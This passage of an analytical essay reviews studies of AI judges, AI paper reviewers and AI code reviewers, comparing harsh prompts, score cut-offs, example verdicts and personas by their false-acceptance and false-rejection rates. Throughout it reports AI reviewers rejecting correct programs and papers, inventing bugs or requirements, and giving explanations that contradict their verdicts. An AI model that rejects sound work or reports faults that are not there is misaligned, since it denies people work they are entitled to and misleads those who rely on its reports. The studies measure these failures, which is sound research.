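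In 35% to 40% of cases where the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, wrong arguments persuaded a judge that had been right. There is no matching figure for judges that corrected themselves, but the small overall loss suggests that many did.

This result counts against assuming that real disagreement helps models as it helped people in the hiring experiment. But it was an unfavourable test of that idea, because the three judges all looked at the same reference answer, whereas the people in the experiment had different facts to combine.

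### Detailed prompts trade one error for another

Larger and newer judges also get stricter when their instructions change. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The models graded 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and they could see the reference answers.

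The basic prompt only stated the task. The most detailed one added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. It also set a stricter standard, under which a single critical error failed an answer even if the final result looked plausible.

The drop from 81% to 52% mentioned earlier is in leniency, which the researchers define as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. This share can fall because the judge accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more right ones. For example, if a judge made only false acceptances and then added an equal number of false rejections, its leniency would drop from 100% to 50% even though it caught no more wrong answers.

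The error totals make it possible to separate the two. Each prompt produced 1,200 verdicts per model.

| Judges | False acceptances, basic prompt | False acceptances, detailed prompt | False rejections, basic prompt | False rejections, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
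| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |

Overall, the detailed prompt removed 81 false acceptances and added 150 false rejections. Accuracy barely registered this, falling from 96.6% to 96.0%.

With the harsh prompt, gpt-oss accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, which looks like a lower threshold for rejection. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra did worse, each rejecting about 50 more right answers without catching any more wrong ones. Gemini, by far the most lenient of the ten judges, accepted 13 fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, as expected if harshness corrects leniency.

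The study doesn't say how many of the 600 answers were right, so d′ can't be calculated exactly. If between 30% and 70% were right, the d′ calculated from the combined totals fell by 0.3 to 0.4. On average, the detailed prompt seems to have made the judges slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The answer key may exaggerate this loss. When at least 90% of the 60 designs gave an answer the same verdict, the researchers treated that verdict as correct. Two-thirds of the designs used the shorter prompts, so the key would probably count an answer as right if it had the right result but a serious error in its reasoning. A judge that followed the detailed prompt and failed that answer would then be marked wrong.

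Reasoning effort made almost no difference. The judges made 623 errors at the default effort level and 644 at the low level, and the share of false acceptances was similar. This fits the idea that extra reasoning doesn't make a judge strict by itself, and that it mattered in the persona study because of what the weaker judges were reasoning about.

### Asking for certainty, or moving the cut-off

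Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with rewards based on the verdicts of judges that could not see a reference answer. An accepted answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned nothing.

The main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was too lenient. On a set of questions about well-known people and places, it accepted 70% of one model's answers and 80% of the other's, including a third to a half of the wrong answers. A model trained with this judge learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance needed a stricter judge.

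Asking the judge to be strict had little effect. When told to say yes only if an answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it", the judge rejected 10.4% of the first model's correct answers, up from 8.9%, and 12.6% of the second's, up from 11.2%. It still accepted 68% of all the first model's answers and 76% of all the second's.

The instruction's effect on wrong answers is less clear, because the study doesn't report how many of them the judge accepted under it. For the second model, acceptance fell by about four percentage points, and rejecting more right answers can explain only about one of those points. The rest may have come mostly from rejecting more wrong answers, which would make this a rather good prompt. However, the figures are rounded and use slightly different definitions of a right answer, so they are only weak evidence of this.

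A numerical cut-off gave much more control. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Yue and Vance could see how likely the judge was to say yes and accept an answer only if that probability was above a chosen level. The table shows the results for the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had answered 83% of the questions correctly. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the two error rates.

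| Probability required | All answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 13% | 49% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 26% | 18% | 78% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 42% | 6% | 76% |
| 0.98 | 37% | 56% | 2% | 71% |

The judge's assessment of each answer is the same in every row, and only the cut-off differs. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced false acceptances by almost two-thirds and increased balanced accuracy by nine points, without a harsh prompt.

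Making the judge even stricter mostly led it to reject more right answers. A judge that accepts 37% of the answers when 83% are right has to reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55%, of the right ones, even if every answer it accepts is right. This judge rejected 56%, so almost all its false rejections were unavoidable at that level of strictness. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

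The right answers that a strict judge rejects can also be concentrated in one topic. Llama correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, and at the strictest cut-off the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on new questions about former states, and it refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

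Changing the verdicts on the 12 answers was enough to produce this effect. In a version with a milder cut-off, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances and 90% when all were rejections. The problem barely showed in its overall accuracy or in how often it said "I don't know."

None of these rejections came from a harsh prompt. But anything that raises the confidence required to accept an answer will tend to make a judge reject the answers to which it assigns the least confidence, and those may all be about the same subject. Anyone using a strict judge should therefore check which correct answers it rejects, as well as how many.

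### Showing the judge more rejections

Worked examples can also make a judge stricter without an instruction to be harsh. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Llama-3.1-8B graded the same 200 answers about videos from each of two datasets four times, each time with a different set of four example verdicts. It became far more lenient when most of the examples were acceptances, while its acceptance rate stayed close to the human consensus when most were rejections.

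The error counts also show what happened to its discriminability. On one dataset, NExT-QA, human graders accepted 113 of the 200 answers, which gives these figures:

| Examples shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptance, 3 rejections | 62% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 2 of each, set A | 54% | 37% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 2 of each, set B | 62% | 32% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
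| 3 acceptances, 1 rejection | 24% | 6% | 0.84 | 1.12 |

The mostly accepting examples moved the criterion far, while d′ stayed within the range of the other three sets. The other dataset shows the same pattern, which is good evidence that material in a prompt can move a judge's threshold without changing what it can detect. The two balanced sets differ more in d′ than most of the others, but with only 200 answers, much of that could be chance.

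It is less clear why examples made up mostly of rejections had no matching effect. The researchers suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, which the examples first had to overcome. They didn't record how close each verdict was to going the other way, which they would have needed to test this. The result also contrasts with the earlier finding that negative cues usually swayed judges of AI agents more easily than positive ones did. Those cues were about the work being judged, and a judge may take a bad report on that work more seriously than examples of other work being rejected.

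The experiment used only one small judge and one mostly rejecting set, which contained three rejections and one acceptance. The mostly accepting set also had a different mix of question types, although the researchers argue that this difference was too small to explain such a large effect. They didn't try a set of only rejections, which might have lowered the judge's acceptance rate.

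## Do critical reviewers judge research papers better?

A research paper has no reference answer. A reviewer has to decide whether the methods are sound and whether the result is new and important, so researchers who test AI reviewers usually treat the conference's decision as correct. This makes paper review a harder test of harsh prompting than answer grading. It is probably also a more relevant one, because a harsh reviewer can find many faults in a paper, whereas the judges that graded answers mostly had to compare two of them.

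Conference decisions are a noisy measure of paper quality. In 2021, two committees at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, independently reviewed the same papers. The second committee accepted only 48% of the papers that the first had accepted, according to *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that each committee's assessment of a paper is its true quality plus independent noise, and that each committee accepts the quarter it rates highest. Agreement of 48% then implies that noise accounts for about half of the variation in a committee's assessments. Under these assumptions, even a reviewer who perceived quality perfectly would have a balanced accuracy of only about 75% against either committee's decisions.

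AI reviewers also tend to score papers too high. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. The average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from each of two downloadable models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL.

A harsh prompt that took 2.5 points off every GPT-5 score would bring its average into line with the human reviewers' average. That could be useful, because GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones. (The gap for human reviewers was 1.53, although their scores also influenced the decisions.) Llama gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03, so lowering all of its scores would make it less generous but wouldn't help it tell the two groups apart.

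### One model, thirteen personas

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a critical reviewer. In it, gpt-oss-120b reviewed 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025 under 13 personas. The critical persona was sceptical and looked for flaws in a paper's methods, comparisons and claims to novelty. The permissive persona assumed good faith and emphasised strengths. The default persona followed the conference's criteria without a particular slant.

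The critical persona matched the conference's decision to accept or reject on 53.6% of the papers, the permissive one on 46.8% and the default one on 70.6%. Sahu and colleagues also report macro-averaged recall, which here equals balanced accuracy. It was 50.1% for the critical persona, 50.3% for the permissive one and 71.5% for the default. By this measure, the critical persona was no better than the permissive one, and both were at chance.

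Judging by their other scores, the critical persona appears to have accepted about two papers, both correctly, and rejected the rest, while the permissive persona appears to have rejected about six and accepted the rest. The critical persona was more accurate only because the conference had rejected slightly more than half of the papers in the set.

Sahu and colleagues deliberately wrote the critical persona to be biased towards rejection, so this was not a fair test of asking a model to be rigorous. But the model could tell good papers from bad under the default persona, and the critical persona made its verdicts useless.

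Other personas had a kind of expertise instead of an attitude. The theorist focused on conceptual rigour, the pedagogical reviewer on clear explanation and the empiricist on evidence. The table compares them using rates calculated from the reported scores.

| Persona | Rejected papers it rejected | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1% | 0% | 50% | – | – |
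| Default | 59% | 16% | 72% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Theorist | 68% | 24% | 72% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Pedagogical | 89% | 51% | 69% | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Empiricist | 87% | 55% | 66% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Critical | 100% | almost 100% | 50% | – | – |

(The paper labels the rates for the three expert personas as false-positive and false-negative rates, but they match its accuracy figures only if they are shares of correct verdicts.)

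Expertise didn't help much either. The theorist did about as well as the default persona, and the other two did worse. The theorist, the pedagogical reviewer and the default persona were about equally good at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, and differed mainly in how readily they rejected. The default persona was lenient, which fits the first view of harshness. But even the best possible rejection threshold would have raised its accuracy only from 70.6% to about 73%, so a harsh prompt could have improved accuracy only slightly and could have reduced it a lot.

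The conference's official reviewer guidelines turned out to work rather like a harsh instruction. Sahu and colleagues ran the three expert personas with and without them:

| Persona | Rejected papers rejected, without → with | Accepted papers rejected, without → with | Balanced accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 42% → 71% | 4% → 26% | 69% → 72% |
| Pedagogical | 81% → 91% | 30% → 55% | 75% → 68% |
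| Empiricist | 56% → 86% | 16% → 56% | 70% → 65% |

All three became much stricter. This helped the theorist, which had been by far the most lenient, and hurt the other two. The empiricist had also been lenient, but the guidelines pushed it well past the best threshold. d′ fell by 0.2 to 0.4 for all three, so the guidelines don't seem to have made the model any better at telling good papers from bad ones.

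Sahu and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of reviews on depth, clarity and usefulness to the paper's authors, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The critical persona's reviews scored 423, the second lowest of the 13, while the empiricist's scored 1,558. One criterion was whether a review balanced strengths and weaknesses, so one-sided reviews were bound to lose points.

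### What a critical voice adds to a panel

Combining the personas gave the best results, with an accuracy of 81.8% and a balanced accuracy of 80.1%. A meta-reviewer, playing the senior academic who makes the final recommendation, read all the reviews and a reply that a model wrote on the authors' behalf. It checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related research, discarded the unsupported ones and weighed the rest by importance.

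That is close to the 83.9% accuracy of the average human reviewer, who had the advantage of having influenced the decisions. It also exceeds the rough ceiling of 75% calculated above, probably because this set was easier to judge than a normal batch of submissions. The conference had singled out 593 of the 893 accepted papers for talks or special attention.

The winning panel included the critical persona, but the main results don't include the same panel without it, so we can't tell whether it helped. A simple majority vote of all the personas was 75.1% accurate, and the critical persona can hardly have mattered there. It voted to reject almost every paper and the permissive persona voted to accept almost every paper, so their votes cancelled out and the other 11 personas decided the outcome.

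The critical persona's verdicts were uninformative, but the meta-reviewer also read its objections and could have learned from those. One of them may be right, and a fact-checker can keep it and drop the others. This is probably the most plausible way for a harsh persona to help, but the study didn't test it separately.

Adding reviewers did not always improve accuracy. A meta-reviewer that read reviews from only the three best personas was 74.8% accurate, and adding a group labelled "Base" cut this to 61.2%. If "Base" means the default, permissive and critical personas, then adding the permissive and critical ones probably lowered accuracy in that smaller panel.

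### Changing the cut-off instead of the tone

A cut-off on scores can replace a harsh prompt in paper review too. An early example is the automated reviewer that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built for *The AI Scientist*, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In the published prompt, they tell the reviewer, "Be critical and cautious in your decision," and instruct it to give bad scores and reject if the paper is bad or the reviewer is unsure.

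Lu and colleagues tried this reviewer on 500 submissions to ICLR 2022, using several models that are long out of date. They first used each model's own decision to accept or reject, then instead applied a cut-off to its overall score.

| Model | Basis of the verdict | Rejected papers rejected | Accepted papers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Own decision | 5% | 0% | 52% |
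| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cut-off of 8 | 80% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | Own decision | 99% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | Cut-off of 6 | 78% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, with an example review | Own decision | 96% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, with an example review | Cut-off of 6 | 69% | 39% | 65% |

The harsh prompt had no consistent effect on how strict the models were. Claude accepted nearly everything despite being told to reject when unsure, while GPT-4o mini rejected nearly everything. Using a cut-off suited to each model gave them almost the same error rates. Their scores were about equally informative, but the prompt had left Claude's threshold for acceptance far too low and GPT-4o mini's far too high.

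The cut-off roughly halved the share of accepted papers that GPT-4o wrongly rejected, but GPT-4o also accepted many more of the papers that the conference had rejected. Balanced accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, while plain accuracy fell from 70% to 66% because the conference had rejected most of the papers. GPT-4o's measured d′, which reflects how well it distinguishes good papers from bad ones, fell slightly, from about 1.0 to 0.8.

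This experiment can't show whether the harsh wording was better than a neutral one, because Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison of tones. They tested the effects of giving the model an example review, having it reflect on its own review and pooling several reviews. The experiment does show that a cut-off is again easier to control than a prompt, since a user can try every cut-off on the scores from a single run, while each new prompt needs a new run.

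A later version of the reviewer, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite bias, toward accepting papers. It combined five reviews into a final decision. On ICLR 2025 papers, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training, it rejected 48% of the papers the conference had rejected and 17% of those the conference had accepted.

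The same paper reports that in the NeurIPS experiment, the second human committee rejected 83% of the papers the first had rejected and 52% of those it had accepted. The automated reviewer has the same two error rates as the human committee, but swapped. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66% and a d′ of about 0.9, but the criterion is 0.5 for the model and −0.5 for the humans. The papers came from different conferences, so the match is partly luck. Still, someone who saw only how many bad papers each accepted would think the model a much worse reviewer than it was.

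### Asking which paper is better

Another option is to remove the threshold by asking the model which of two papers is better. The model can't be lenient or harsh, because it has to pick one. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini make many such comparisons among 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024 and used the results to rank them all. As a baseline, they had the same model review and score each paper in the usual way. Most of those scores were 6 or 7, so they did little to distinguish good papers from bad.

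Zhang and colleagues judged both methods by how often other researchers later cited the chosen papers. The top-ranked papers averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 11.4 for papers chosen by score and 8.6 for papers chosen at random. The papers the conference accepted averaged 19.4.

Some of this gain may come from reading the papers repeatedly rather than from comparing them, since the model would have read each paper about 28 times over 100,000 comparisons. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. The ranking favoured less novel topics and papers from a few prestigious institutions, and both could attract citations for reasons other than quality.

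The ranking did much less well when judged against the conference's decisions. It accepted 41% of the papers the conference had accepted and 27% of those it had rejected, a balanced accuracy of 57%. Whether comparing papers made the model a better reviewer therefore depends on which measure is right, and neither is very good.

### Papers with planted errors

Planting errors avoids both yardsticks, because the researchers know what is wrong. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content, and ranged from subtle ones, such as a changed second decimal, to blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Each AI reviewer read three faulty copies of every paper, with up to four planted errors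 in each, and one clean copy.

Three models reviewed the papers under two prompts. One was a single sentence requesting a journal referee's report. The other was a 978-line structured prompt that collected the instructions from Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system, which checks mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues separately. The structured prompt instructs models to search for faults, in much more specific terms than "be critical". The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found.

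| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, structured | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

The prompt helped the weaker models most. It didn't need to be so long, at least for GPT-5.5, which found 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of the machine learning errors with a shorter version.

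If the structured prompt had only made the models more willing to object, they should also have raised more false objections to the clean copies. In Zubeldia and colleagues' data, the prompt had a mixed effect on the share of objections to clean copies that were clearly false. In astrophysics, this share fell from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude. In machine learning, it rose for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%.

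But on the clean machine learning papers, the share of false objections rose only because GPT-5.5 made fewer sound ones. It made 131 objections with the one-sentence prompt, of which 12 (9%) were false, and 69 with the structured prompt, of which 9 (13%) were false. With the structured prompt it also found 17 percentage points more of the planted errors, so it seems to have become better at telling real errors from sound work rather than just readier to object. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because language models did much of the checking and each field had only 15 papers.

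The same change of prompt had an even larger effect on Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs as well as read. It found 32 percentage points more of the planted errors in astrophysics and 39 points more in machine learning, and the share of false objections fell in both fields. The structured prompt also led the agent to collect more evidence. In the astrophysics runs, it wrote and ran 21 longer scripts to check papers under that prompt and none under the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools.

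None of these reviewers had to accept or reject a paper, and the planted errors don't test whether a model can recognise an important result. Objections about mathematics were also much less reliable than those about general issues. Across the leading systems, 3% of the general objections were clearly false, compared with 30% of the mathematical ones in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Authors who get a severe AI review should therefore check its mathematical objections before changing any equations.

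## Does telling a model to look for faults find more real ones?

The AI reviewers that searched papers for planted errors produced lists of faults, not verdicts to accept or reject, and a false alarm on a list does less harm than a false rejection. A correct program that a judge model rejects is discarded if nobody looks at it again, whereas a programmer can check a wrongly reported fault and dismiss it within a few minutes. A suspicious prompt could therefore be bad for verdicts but still good for lists, as long as somebody checks the list.

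### Measuring a list of faults

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the model reports. Suppose a program contains 10 bugs and a model reports 20, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 40% here.

Some prompts require the model to report at least one problem, which forces a false report whenever the work has none. If 10 programs in 100 contain one bug each, a model that must report a fault in every program will make at least 90 false reports. Even if it finds all 10 bugs, its precision can't exceed 10%. If any reported fault counts as a rejection, all 100 programs are rejected. Letting the model answer "no faults found" removes this problem.

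Low precision can still be acceptable. If checking a report takes ten minutes and catching a real bug saves two hours, a report is worth checking when it has more than a one in twelve chance of being real. A University of Wisconsin–Madison course guide, UW-Madison DSI's *Guide*, relies on this reasoning when it gives students a sceptical review prompt that includes "Favor false positives over false negatives." A student who didn't write the code must then judge every finding, and can dismiss one only by explaining, with evidence, why it is wrong.

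False reports matter more when reports take little effort to produce and someone else has to check them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their scheme for rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and another also asked for a brief reason. The "full" prompt told the model that if it answered no, it should explain the problem, referring to particular lines or behaviours,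 and then fix the code.

The full prompt made models reject more correct programs than the verdict-only prompt did, by 3.8 to 52.0 percentage points depending on the model and task set. The largest rise was for GPT-4o on the Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) task set, where it rejected 35.9% of correct programs under the verdict-only prompt and 87.9% under the full one. Averaged over all models and task sets, false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while acceptance of buggy programs fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Balanced accuracy therefore fell from about 73% to 66%.

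The full prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix. If GPT-4o followed that order, writing the explanation can't have caused it to reject the code, so the request for a fix alone may have been enough. Consistent with this, in 93% of the 61 cases where its explanation contradicted its verdict, GPT-4o rejected the program and then described it as correct.

When models rejected programs labelled correct, nearly half of their explanations were claims of a logic error, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

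All the prompts addressed the model as a senior software engineer and differed only in how much they asked it to write. None told it to be harsh, apply a stricter standard or assume that the code was broken. The experiment shows that asking for more output can make a model more likely to reject code, but it doesn't show what a harsher tone would do. It is still relevant to harsh prompting because people who ask for a brutal critique usually want reasons and corrections too. A test that compares such a request with a bare yes-or-no question changes both the tone and the amount of output requested.

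### The same experiment with better labels

Jin and Chen assumed the programs labelled correct really were correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, checked the labels before repeating the experiment with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Many of the labels were unreliable. The released tests for MBPP defined checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. The collection's 533 pairs of programs covered only 91 different tasks, so the same "correct" program appeared about six times on average. Eight of these "correct" programs failed stronger tests, and they appeared in 46 pairs. More than half of the different MBPP programs labeled buggy didn't run, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompt told models to ignore. At least 28 of those appeared to be correct except for the indentation.

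If a program labelled correct has a real bug, a model that spots it is counted as making a false rejection. A prompt that leads models to find more bugs also leads them to find more in these mislabelled programs, so bad labels can inflate both the overall error rate and the measured harm of the prompt.

Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with the stronger tests, which left 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones, including Java versions of some tasks. On these, the full prompt raised false rejection by 5.4 points on average, and by 2.6 to 8.3 points for individual models. But some of the remaining programs labeled correct were still wrong. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

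To find such cases, Farrag searched for valid inputs that would break each supposedly correct program that a model had rejected under the full prompt. In all, 79 programs that had passed the audit turned out to be defective. Removing them, and restoring some programs that the audit had wrongly excluded, cut the rise in false rejection to 2.2 points.

| Models and labels | Correct rejected, verdict only | Correct rejected, full prompt | Buggy accepted, verdict only | Buggy accepted, full prompt |
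|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Six current models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Six current models, after adjudication | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Bad labels explain only part of the difference between the two studies. Even with the original labels, the current models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older models did. Better models are a likely reason, although the settings changed too. In a separate comparison, the full prompt raised the false rejection rate by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by 1.9 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that models had rejected.

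The full prompt appears to lower the threshold for rejection. After adjudication, d′ is about 4.1 for the verdict-only prompt and 4.0 for the full one, while the criterion falls from −0.27 to −0.42. On the audited programs, the full prompt turned 158 acceptances of correct programs into rejections, but only 22 of about 270 rejections (8%) into acceptances. When the same model saw the same prompt twice, 17% of rejections became acceptances. There is therefore no sign that the full prompt changed how the model ranked the programs.

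The full prompt was slightly worse for someone who only wants verdicts, but probably well worth using for someone who also reads the fixes and explanations. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests, or 85.1% on the two collections with the strongest tests. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. Among 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, the full prompt would add about two false rejections and supply about nine working fixes.

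The danger comes from fixes to correct programs. Among the audited programs, 17.5% of these fixes broke the program or didn't run. Models also damage correct work when told it is faulty, so a false alarm can do harm if software applies the fixes automatically.

### Longer lists, real bugs and invented ones

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers who spent about 50 minutes on each program. But critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch the inserted bug and to include invented bugs or trivial complaints.

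The researchers forced CriticGPT to keep quoting passages of the code and commenting on them, collected 28 candidate critiques, and chose the one with the best combination of predicted quality and length. Giving more weight to length produced more thorough critiques with more false claims. The researchers could therefore adjust the balance between thoroughness and false claims without rewording the prompt, much like moving the cut-off on a judge's scores.

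Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list, often deleting items from it, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer invented ones. CriticGPT was an early model reviewing short programs, and the exact rates are out of date.

Newer models can report more faults without becoming less precise. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 software projects for faults as the projects stood in January 2025, then compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned for longer, it reported 6,636 faults instead of 2,027, and its recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Its precision stayed about the same, at 7.1% compared with 6.5%.

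Most of the findings missing from the answer key were probably real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed, so the 7% precision makes the lists look far less accurate than they were. A panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of these findings and confirmed 84%, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel.

How much code the models checked at once mattered even more than how long they reasoned. When asked to check a whole project at once, they found fewer than 1% of the bugs. Having them check small groups of files separately raised recall about tenfold. Paina and colleagues didn't vary how harsh the prompts were, but their results suggest that a user who wants to find more real bugs should first give the model less code at a time and let it reason longer.

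The web company Zivtech did vary harshness, testing two versions of its own code reviewer, harsh-critic, against an ordinary critic. Zivtech's *harsh-critic Performance* (2026) reports overall scores of 15.1% for the ordinary critic, 22.1% for the first version and 58.6% for the second, nicknamed "Even Harsher". The second version found 51.8% of the real problems, but its false-positive rate also rose, to 78.7%. Zivtech considers this an acceptable trade-off.

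These figures are weak evidence about the effect of harshness. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet and the second on Claude Opus, a larger model, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from the prompt. The second prompt also added checklists, new perspectives to review from and a step in which the model questioned its own findings.

The overall score makes the comparison even less informative. It combines detection, coverage, breadth of perspectives and quality of evidence but doesn't penalize false alarms, so inventing faults doesn't lower a reviewer's score. The second version also becomes more adversarial when the work looks clean, to avoid approving it carelessly. This may catch hidden faults, but it also pushes the model hardest to find faults in the work least likely to have any.

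### Turning a suspicion into evidence

The most useful findings are ones a reader can check without trusting the model. In one review from Farrag's study, Claude Haiku reported a fault in a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the program on 35 and 21 and showed that after one step it would keep calling itself with 14 and 21 forever. It also supplied a corrected line, which returned the right answer, 7. A programmer could confirm both the fault and the correction in a minute.

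When a model proposes a fix, a program can do some of the checking. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fixed one on the same tests:

- If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix wasn't needed, and the filter overturns the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.

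On one collection of tasks, the filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, which used tests that actually ran, the filter cut false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. If the tests miss a bug, the filter may accept a program that had been correctly rejected.

Testing a fix can show that the fix works without showing that the original program was broken. Farrag also had a coding agent review 300 programs and allowed it to run them. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18% of the correct ones.

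*CIVER* (2026) tests an objection by checking whether it persists after a targeted repair and after an unrelated change. If the objection describes a real bug, it should disappear after the repair but remain after the unrelated change. An objection that remains after both probably has little to do with the code.

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, had a second model attack the first one's findings on 100 real proposals to change software, and scored the results against human reviewers' comments. Adding this critic at first made the reviews worse, lowering F1 from 0.495 for a single reviewer to 0.457. In one case the critic agreed with the reviewer's vague findings and added another vague one. In another it identified a real bug, then dropped it when the reviewer disagreed without citing any code.

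Qiu and Gill then required evidence. The critic had to say whether its disagreement rested on specific code or was only a concern. If it was only a concern, the reviewer had to either cite code that confirmed the fault or drop the finding. F1 rose to 0.533. They wrote these rules after studying failures on the same 100 proposals, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. But both versions used the same number of models in the same arrangement, which suggests that requiring evidence helped more than having an opponent.

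Agarwal went furthest in assigning agents to oppose claims, in a month-long search for security flaws in widely used software. Some agents proposed flaws and others were told to disprove them. The opposing agents saw each claim without the proposer's reasoning, so that it couldn't sway them, and they had to cite the code in any refutation. They eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The remaining candidates led to four official vulnerability records.

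The agents in the search also sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. In an early round, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. Another agent compiled the software, ran three tests and found that the flaw didn't exist. In a different library, the agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. An agent told to argue the other side then found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes.

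After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal required an actual test of every candidate, where possible, before reporting it. Agarwal did not run a comparison without the opponents or count the real flaws they wrongly eliminated, so their 79% rejection rate doesn't show how well they told real flaws from false ones.

### Proofs, where one objection can be enough

Nobody can test an ordinary written proof by running it, but a single serious error makes it invalid. This suggests combining several checks strictly, by rejecting the proof if any of them finds an error.

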